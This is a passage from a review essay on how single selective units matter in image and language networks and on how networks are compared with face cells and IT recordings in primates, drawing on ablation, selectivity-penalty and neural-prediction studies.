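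Morcos and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of units in random order. Networks that had memorised photographs with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. They concluded that networks that generalise well depend less on single units, and suggested that highly selective units might be harmful.

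### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialised unit does, because an average over hundreds of classes can hide a severe drop in accuracy on a few. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. It used AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

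One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

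Removing a single unit caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the units in that layer. Even if ablation changed some answers at random, the worst of 365 classes would show a sizeable drop, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, each a weighted sum of many units' responses. Removing single units did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing these mixtures.

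The more selective units did matter less to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal harmed the class it affected most. A simple classifier, given the units' selectivity for each class, correctly predicted which class would be harmed most in 38% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for groups of units that mattered to a class, by repeatedly removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy for that class. On average, accuracy for the class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

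The two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that when a face-selective unit is removed, the network's performance on faces and on other things has to be measured separately, because its overall score may hardly change. Experimenters made the same separate measurements when they silenced face cells in monkeys.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can miss a unit's contribution if other units do the same job. Suppose a later unit recognises a dog when the sum of two inputs exceeds 5, and each input is 10 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Removing either input doesn't affect recognition, but removing both stops the unit from recognising dogs. Ablation also cannot show whether the network could have learned its task without the removed unit, because that unit was present during training.

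Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing the training. To the classification error that training reduces, they added a term for selectivity:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity index

If α is negative, selective units add to the loss, so training makes them less selective. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity index of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. If α is positive, training makes the units more selective. The researchers left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one represents a class.

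They penalised selectivity in three convolutional networks:

| Network and training images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a small version of ImageNet | Fell from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, a small version of ImageNet | Fell from 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Fell 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Fell about 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
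| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Fell fivefold | Fell by 0.5% |
| Similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Fell tenfold | Fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest reward significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

A network can do well with units of low selectivity because later layers combine their responses. Suppose one unit responds with 6 to dogs and 4 to cats, and another with 4 to dogs and 6 to cats. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.2, but a later layer that subtracts the second response from the first gets 2 for dogs and −2 for cats.

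To check whether the penalty only moved selectivity from single units into weighted sums of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums. Stronger penalties made even these sums less selective in most layers, so the selectivity had not simply moved. The sums' selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, probably because the output layer needs information about classes in the layers just before it.

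Ablation tests whether a trained network depends on a particular unit, while a selectivity penalty tests whether a network can learn the task with less selective units. Both can be true for the same task. The network that lost 23 points on youth hostels depended on its bed unit, but another network might learn to recognise youth hostels from many units that each respond only slightly more to beds.

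Silencing cells in a monkey is like ablating units in a network. Neuroscience has no close equivalent of the penalty on selectivity. The closest is raising monkeys without letting them see faces, but that removes their experience of faces as well as the selectivity.

### Selectivity early in training

Training produces many selective units, which is puzzling if networks hardly need them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. They divided each network into four successive modules.

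Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three modules and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last module.

The researchers then penalised selectivity in the first three modules, using α = −20. When the penalty began at the start of training, the networks finished significantly less accurate. When it began after five epochs, or even after one, they did almost as well as networks without a penalty. When the researchers applied the penalty from the start but lifted it after a few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs.

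Selectivity in these modules therefore seems to matter mainly in the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a single weighted sum, so class-selective units in early layers give later layers a crude shortcut to the answer. The selective units that remain after training would be left over from this phase. They found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly in the first epochs than later, which supports this explanation.

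But the experiment cannot fully separate a need for selectivity from a general fragility early in training, because networks pushed towards very high selectivity in the first four epochs also did much worse than normal. A weak penalty on selectivity (α = −1) made little difference even when applied from the start of training, which fits the 2020 results.

Ablation gave similar results. In the first three modules, removing the most selective units did more harm early in training than later, but always less than removing random units. In the last module, removing the most selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training. This matters for comparisons with face cells because researchers usually look for face-selective units in a network's later layers, where selectivity is most likely to be linked to function.

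### Separate units for faces and objects

None of these experiments tested face recognition. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained some convolutional networks to recognise people, some to recognise objects and some to do both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other. Those trained on both largely separated the two tasks into different sets of units, although their design did not require it.

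Dobs and colleagues ranked a network's units by how much removing them impaired each task, then removed the units most important for one task. Removing the units most important for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those most important for objects did the reverse.

Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. Either result alone would be weaker evidence. If recognising faces were just the more delicate task, almost any damage would impair it more than object recognition, and no damage would have the opposite effect. The patients R.M. and C.K., who had opposite difficulties, provide the same kind of evidence about the human brain.

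The double dissociation concerns units chosen for their effect on performance, which may not be the units that respond most to faces. A unit could help tell people apart by responding weakly to some faces and moderately to others, and a localizer that looks for strong responses to faces might miss it. The results of Morcos and colleagues give reason to expect that the two methods would select different units.

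Dobs and colleagues also found some separation for other visual categories, though the amount varied. Faces may therefore be a strong example of the separation that occurs whenever a network has to learn several demanding tasks.

Prince and colleagues instead chose units by their tuning. In their self-supervised AlexNet, they used a localizer to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, then removed each group in turn from all layers at once. Removing a whole group reduces the problem of units that duplicate one another.

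The network had not been trained to identify categories, so Prince and colleagues first fitted weighted sums of the responses in its second-to-last layer to identify ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They favoured weights that were mostly close to zero, so that each class depended on few units. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring 61.5% of the time. They kept the weights fixed during the ablations so that the readout could not adjust to the missing units.

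Removing different groups of units harmed different classes. The accuracy losses across all 1,000 classes from removing face-selective units had a correlation of −0.21 with those from removing scene-selective units. The average correlation across all pairs of groups was 0.02. The result also held with an ordinary readout, so it did not depend on the sparse weights.

A correlation near zero could also arise if the ablations had only tiny, random effects. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Prince and colleagues could predict the deficits from how strongly each class activated the removed units. A more serious limitation is that ImageNet has no class for human faces. The test shows that the network's face-selective units help it recognise some other classes, but does not measure how much they help it detect a face or tell people apart.

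*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022) describes units that responded differently to different individuals in a network already trained to recognise people. These units also distinguished people who had not been used to select them, and manipulating the network indicated that they were important for recognition. Most of the faces looked straight ahead with a neutral expression, so the study could not test whether the network needs these units to recognise someone from a new angle. The researchers suggest comparing the effects of removing units with the difficulties of people who have brain damage.

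All of these experiments remove a unit's selectivity and tolerance together, as silencing does in monkeys. In networks, researchers could separate the two by adapting the selectivity penalty to penalise tolerance to viewpoint during training, while letting selectivity for individuals develop.

### Single units in language models

Researchers are now studying the role of single units, usually called neurons, in language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the strength of its response and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

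For several years, many researchers thought that single units in networks were too muddled to study. One famous unit in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units uses the same units to store unrelated things.

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image network that was the source of much of the early evidence, with changes to its architecture but the same size and training images. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. In smaller versions, units covered broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, instead of mixing unrelated things.

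Cammarata also examined units in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak responses one includes and what counts as a single job. They mainly describe tuning, so they do not show what the model would lose if any of these units were removed.

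*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested the effect of switching units off. For each piece of text, the researchers kept only the units that responded most strongly and set the others to zero. When they kept 320 of 4,096 units in the tested parts of one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 other models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

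These tests set a unit to zero only on words where it responds weakly, so the same unit may stay active on the next word. They show that a model can mostly do without these weak responses, which is useful to know because they are the hardest part of a unit's tuning to describe. The tests do not measure how much the model depends on a selective unit when it responds strongly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, tested function more directly by examining both what makes each unit respond and what it adds to the model's output. They checked their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

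One of their examples shows why tuning and function can give different impressions. A unit in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by what makes it respond, the unit seems to mix two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Bible.

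Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many units are changed, even though most of those units represent something related to the fact. If removing one unit had little effect, that would again be weak evidence that its selectivity is irrelevant.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* steered models' behaviour using the fixed lists of numbers belonging to chosen units, and this worked about as well as methods that require extra training. Like electrical stimulation of face cells, such steering does not show that later stages normally depend on the units' signals.

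## What it shows when a network predicts neural responses

Ablating units in a network can show what they do there, but not whether cells in the brain do the same thing. Researchers compare the two systems by showing them the same images and measuring how well the network's responses match the neurons'.

### Fitting a network to neurons

The usual method predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the outputs u₁, u₂ and so on of one layer:

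r̂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b

A layer often has more units than there are images, so many sets of weights would reproduce the recorded responses exactly, including their chance fluctuations. A common remedy is ridge regression, which looks for the weights that minimise

Σ(r − r̂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here r is the recorded response, the first sum runs over the images, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The researchers then fix the weights and predict responses to images they left out of the fit.

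*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) used 80% of the images for fitting and 20% for testing. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, uses 90% and 10%. According to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), Brain-Score repeats the split ten times and takes the median correlation across neurons. It averages each response from 70 to 170 milliseconds, which would mix the two codes Shi and colleagues found in face cells.

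A neuron's responses to the same image vary, so even a perfect model cannot predict them exactly. The highest correlation a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. If a network's predictions correlate at 0.6 with a neuron's responses and the ceiling is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its square, about 0.56, is the share of the explainable variance the network accounts for.

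In 2014, networks trained only to name objects, not to resemble neurons, predicted IT responses better than earlier models did. This made it plausible that learning to recognise objects leads brains and networks to similar features. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), which fitted networks to recordings from the face patches PL and ML, reports that newer networks predict IT responses less well than older ones, even though they recognise objects more accurately.

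The datasets have also grown. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) fitted 162 networks to IT recordings from two macaques that had seen 22,248 images.

### Comparing similarity matrices

The other common method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitting. Freiwald and Tsao's population similarity matrices show how similarly a face patch responds to each pair of photographs. Researchers can make the same kind of matrix for a network layer and correlate the two matrices. This works even if the patch and the layer have very different numbers of units.

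Two systems can match perfectly on both measures even when their single units are tuned differently. In this invented example, units 1 and 2 form one system, and units 3 and 4 form another.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, left profile | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Person A, right profile | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Person B, left profile | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Person B, right profile | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

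Unit 1 distinguishes the two people regardless of view, and unit 2 distinguishes the two views regardless of person. Units 3 and 4 each change with both person and view. But the distance between any two images is 1.41 times as large in the second system as in the first. For example, the two views of person A are 2 apart in the first system and 2.83 apart in the second. The two systems' similarity matrices therefore correlate perfectly.

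Fitting also succeeds, because unit 1 always equals half of unit 3 plus half of unit 4, minus one half. If that relation holds for other people and views, the second system will predict unit 1's response to new images without error, even though neither of its units is view-invariant.

The difference affects the units' functional roles. The first system cannot tell the two people apart without unit 1, whereas the second can lose either unit and still tell them apart by applying a threshold to the other.

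### Matches with face-selective sites and cells

In 2019, researchers compared similarity matrices from a face-trained network, VGG-Face, with recordings from 33 people with epilepsy. The recordings came from 96 face-selective electrode contacts, each of which picked up the combined activity of many neurons. Each patient saw one or two of three picture sets, with ten faces in each.

The network's intermediate layers matched the brain, but its earliest layers and its last ones, which identify people, did not. The match was significant for two of the three picture sets, and the third showed a similar trend. The match nearly disappeared when the network had random weights, but a network of the same design trained on objects gave a similar pattern, so the match did not depend on training with faces.

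The matching layers were not very tolerant of changes in viewpoint. When the researchers showed the network the same people with their heads turned by about 45 degrees, the match with the original brain responses weakened, and at 90 degrees it disappeared. Removing colour or background made no significant difference. A decoder could identify people across changes of view and appearance 92% of the time from the last layer, but only about 65% of the time from the two layers that best matched the brain responses.

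The human sites therefore seem to resemble a stage that represents how a face looks more than whose it is. However, the patients never saw the turned heads, so their responses might have stayed similar when the head turned. The electrodes also missed the anterior face areas, where a match with the identity layers would be most likely.

Higgins and colleagues (2021) looked for single cells that matched single units in a network. They used a type of autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Its training rewards lists in which each number describes a separate factor. It learned factors such as age and gender from unlabelled faces, and single cells in the face patch AM corresponded closely to some of its units.

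A one-to-one comparison gives stronger evidence about single cells than a good fit does. In the invented example, it would show that unit 1 has no counterpart in the second system.

But in IT more generally, single cells may not be the clearest place to look for meaningful factors. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) analysed responses at 449 IT sites to 447 faces and 932 objects. Directions across the whole population, which are weighted sums of many sites, were easier to interpret than individual sites. Both results may be right, because a cell in one patch could follow a simple factor among faces and still respond to a confusing mixture of objects.

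### Identity layers and moving faces

If networks and brains identified people in the same way, a network's identity layers should match human face areas. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, using 707 four-second videos of unfamiliar faces. They scanned people watching the videos, asked online volunteers to arrange them by facial similarity, and compared the brain responses and the arrangements with three networks trained on faces.

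Layers somewhat before the end of the networks matched the volunteers' arrangements almost as well as the noise ceiling allowed. Together, the best layers of face-trained and object-trained networks explained 27.5% of the variance in the arrangements, compared with 5.4% for the final layers.

The match with the brain was weak throughout and weakest for the final layers. Noise cannot explain this in the posterior face areas, where people's responses agreed well with one another. A decoder using other people's responses there could identify which video a person was watching with over 80% accuracy. In the anterior face areas, the noise ceiling was only about 0.1 to 0.4, so the experiment is a poor test of the regions expected to be most tolerant to viewpoint.

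A different way of identifying people is only one possible explanation for the weak match. The researchers averaged each network's output over the 120 frames of a video, which discards movement. The volunteers also judged appearance, and their arrangements mainly reflected attributes such as gender and age. An identity layer may discard some of the features that people of the same age and gender share.

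### Fabric faces and controversial pairs

Changing one property of a face at a time can show where a mismatch comes from. Shioya, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of facial features and surface quality in monkey area TE*, recorded from 426 units (recorded neurons) in three monkeys, in TE, the central and anterior part of IT. They showed the animals human and monkey faces with different identities and expressions. Some faces had more or less gloss than the originals, and others had a fabric pattern in place of their skin texture.

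The researchers measured how far apart the average responses were for different expressions, identities and surfaces, and scaled the three distances to add up to 1. For human faces, the share for surface was 0.43 to 0.52 in the monkeys and 0.58 to 0.69 in four networks trained on ordinary photographs. For monkey faces, expression had the largest share in two of the monkeys, but surface had the largest in all four networks.

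Training networks on photographs with altered textures sometimes reduced the difference but did not remove it. Cells in the third monkey depended more on surface than cells in the other two, probably because the electrodes were farther back in TE. A network might therefore match one part of TE better than another.

Shioya and colleagues took the networks' responses from the final layer, whose 1,000 units each stand for an object category. Other comparisons have found better matches in earlier layers, so this choice may exaggerate the difference between networks and TE.

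The choice of faces can also hide differences between networks. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, compared six networks with the same basic design but different training. Some learned to identify people, some to rebuild images, one to name objects, and one to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a computer-generated face. The researchers had 864 people rank pairs of faces by how different they looked.

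With randomly chosen frontal faces, all six networks predicted the rankings about equally well. The researchers therefore designed "controversial" pairs, for which the networks' predictions differed as much as possible. These pairs revealed differences in accuracy, but no network was best in every test. For computer-generated heads that were turned, the network that inferred shape and lighting was one of the two best. For realistic faces, the best was the network trained to identify people from real photographs.

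The best layer also changed, from middle layers for frontal computer-generated faces to late layers of the two leading networks for realistic ones. None of the networks reached the noise ceiling. Although these results concern human judgements rather than neural responses, they are a reason for caution about the intermediate-layer match in the epilepsy patients, since a different set of faces might have favoured another layer. The strength of the match in the 2026 comparison with the FFA likewise depended on whether researchers averaged over groups of pictures.

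### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that good prediction does not establish a shared mechanism. Their example, which they credit to Guest and Martin, is a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in completely different ways.

Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs, so that a network could classify each photograph by the position of its patch. When the distances between patches reflected how differently monkey IT responds to the categories, the network's similarity matrix matched IT's as well as the matrix of a network trained on unaltered photographs did. The patches were artificial, so the experiment shows that a similarity score can be misleading, but not how often it is. Natural photographs have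 similar confounds, though. Objects with the same shape often share a texture, so a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of cells that respond to shape.

A network could also rank highly on Brain-Score without tolerating the same changes as IT cells. One of the benchmark's IT datasets varies the size, position and orientation of objects, but the score averages over all these variations.

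A network may score high partly because it provides many different predictors. Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that networks whose responses vary along more dimensions predict IT better, regardless of their design or training. A fairer test would also measure how well neurons predict the network's units.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used responses at 168 IT sites to predict the units of a self-supervised network. The sites explained only 12% of the variance in the units, much less than the units explained in the sites. When they trained networks to concentrate their variation in fewer dimensions, the figure rose to as much as 29%, but the networks then predicted the sites less well. The small number of sites probably lowers these figures, but it cannot explain the increase, because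 both tests used the same sites.

### Replies to the objection

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply that the failure of particular networks does not refute network models in general. They see networks as a language for stating hypotheses precisely enough to test. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) propose different training data and learning algorithms. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) argue that a good model needs both prediction and explanation. The Brain-Score group complains that the critics offer no alternative, and plans to add more kinds of comparison to its ranking.

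In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They object that even a perfect score would not show how the network makes its predictions. They want more experiments that change one property of the images at a time, as Shioya and colleagues later did with the texture of faces.

Bowers and colleagues are also unconvinced by an attempt to go beyond correlation by Sexton and Love, who replaced the activity in one layer of a network with transformed brain responses to the same images. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in another. Bowers and colleagues add that even if accuracy had stayed higher, brain signals about shape could have been substituting for the network's signals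 about texture.

Researchers can also test whether a network shares one specific property with the brain, instead of computing an overall score. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, scanned two monkeys and found that parts of IT that responded to several categories carried more information about the orientation of stripes than strongly category-selective parts did. Several convolutional networks showed the same pattern. The pattern could still have different causes in the two systems, but it is clear which property they share.

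*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies a stricter standard to the dispute, under which data support a claim only if the method would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Fitting a network to a broad set of photographs often fails this standard because many different networks do well. Golan and colleagues point out that networks allow stricter tests because they give a prediction for any image, including images designed to make the prediction fail.

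### Designing images that control neurons

A network that predicts neurons' responses only because of a coincidence in a set of photographs should do badly when it is used to design new images that change those responses. The patch-reading network, for instance, would move patches around, and IT cells would probably hardly respond to that change.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, ran such a test in three macaques. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural images at about ten IT sites and fitted a network to those sites overnight. They then searched by computer for small changes to other photographs that the network predicted would push the sites' activity towards a chosen pattern. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

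Suppose the change in the sites' responses is a list Δ, and the target direction is a list u of length 1. The change divides into two parts:

intended effect = Δ·u

side effects = Δ − (Δ·u)u

If the aim is to excite only the first of two sites, and their responses change by 3 and 1, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1.

At one site, several neurons together fired 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to ordinary photographs. Altered photographs designed for that site raised its average to 514, with little change at the other sites. In four experiments with targets that involved several sites at once, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations of normal activity, about two and a half times the side effects. The researchers also used a sequence of eleven targets for six sites to produce a recognisable "MIT" in the recorded activity.

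The network generally predicted which targets would be easier to reach, but overestimated how much the activity would change. Attempts to lower activity usually had weaker effects. So the network captured much but not all of how small image changes affect these sites.

This is better evidence than a high score on ordinary photographs, because the network had to predict the effects of changes it had not been fitted to. It still does not show that the network's units resemble single cells. In the invented example, a weighted sum of units 3 and 4 always equals the response of unit 1, so the second system could be used to design images that drive unit 1 perfectly.

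The experiment also leaves the sites' functional role open. The monkeys only had to look at the screen, so it did not test whether the new activity changed what they saw or recognised. Adding a task would not settle this by itself, because an altered photograph changes activity from the retina onwards, and any of the affected cells, including unrecorded ones, could cause a change in behaviour. Mehrer and colleagues used a network to guide electrical stimulation, which at least starts in IT rather than in the retina.

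Designed images, combined with silencing, could still help test the functional role of face cells. Experimenters could find small changes to a face that excite a group of face cells and make a monkey mistake one person for another, then silence those cells and show the same images again. If the monkey made fewer mistakes, while its accuracy on equally difficult judgements about other objects stayed the same, the cells' activity would probably be part of the cause of the mistakes.
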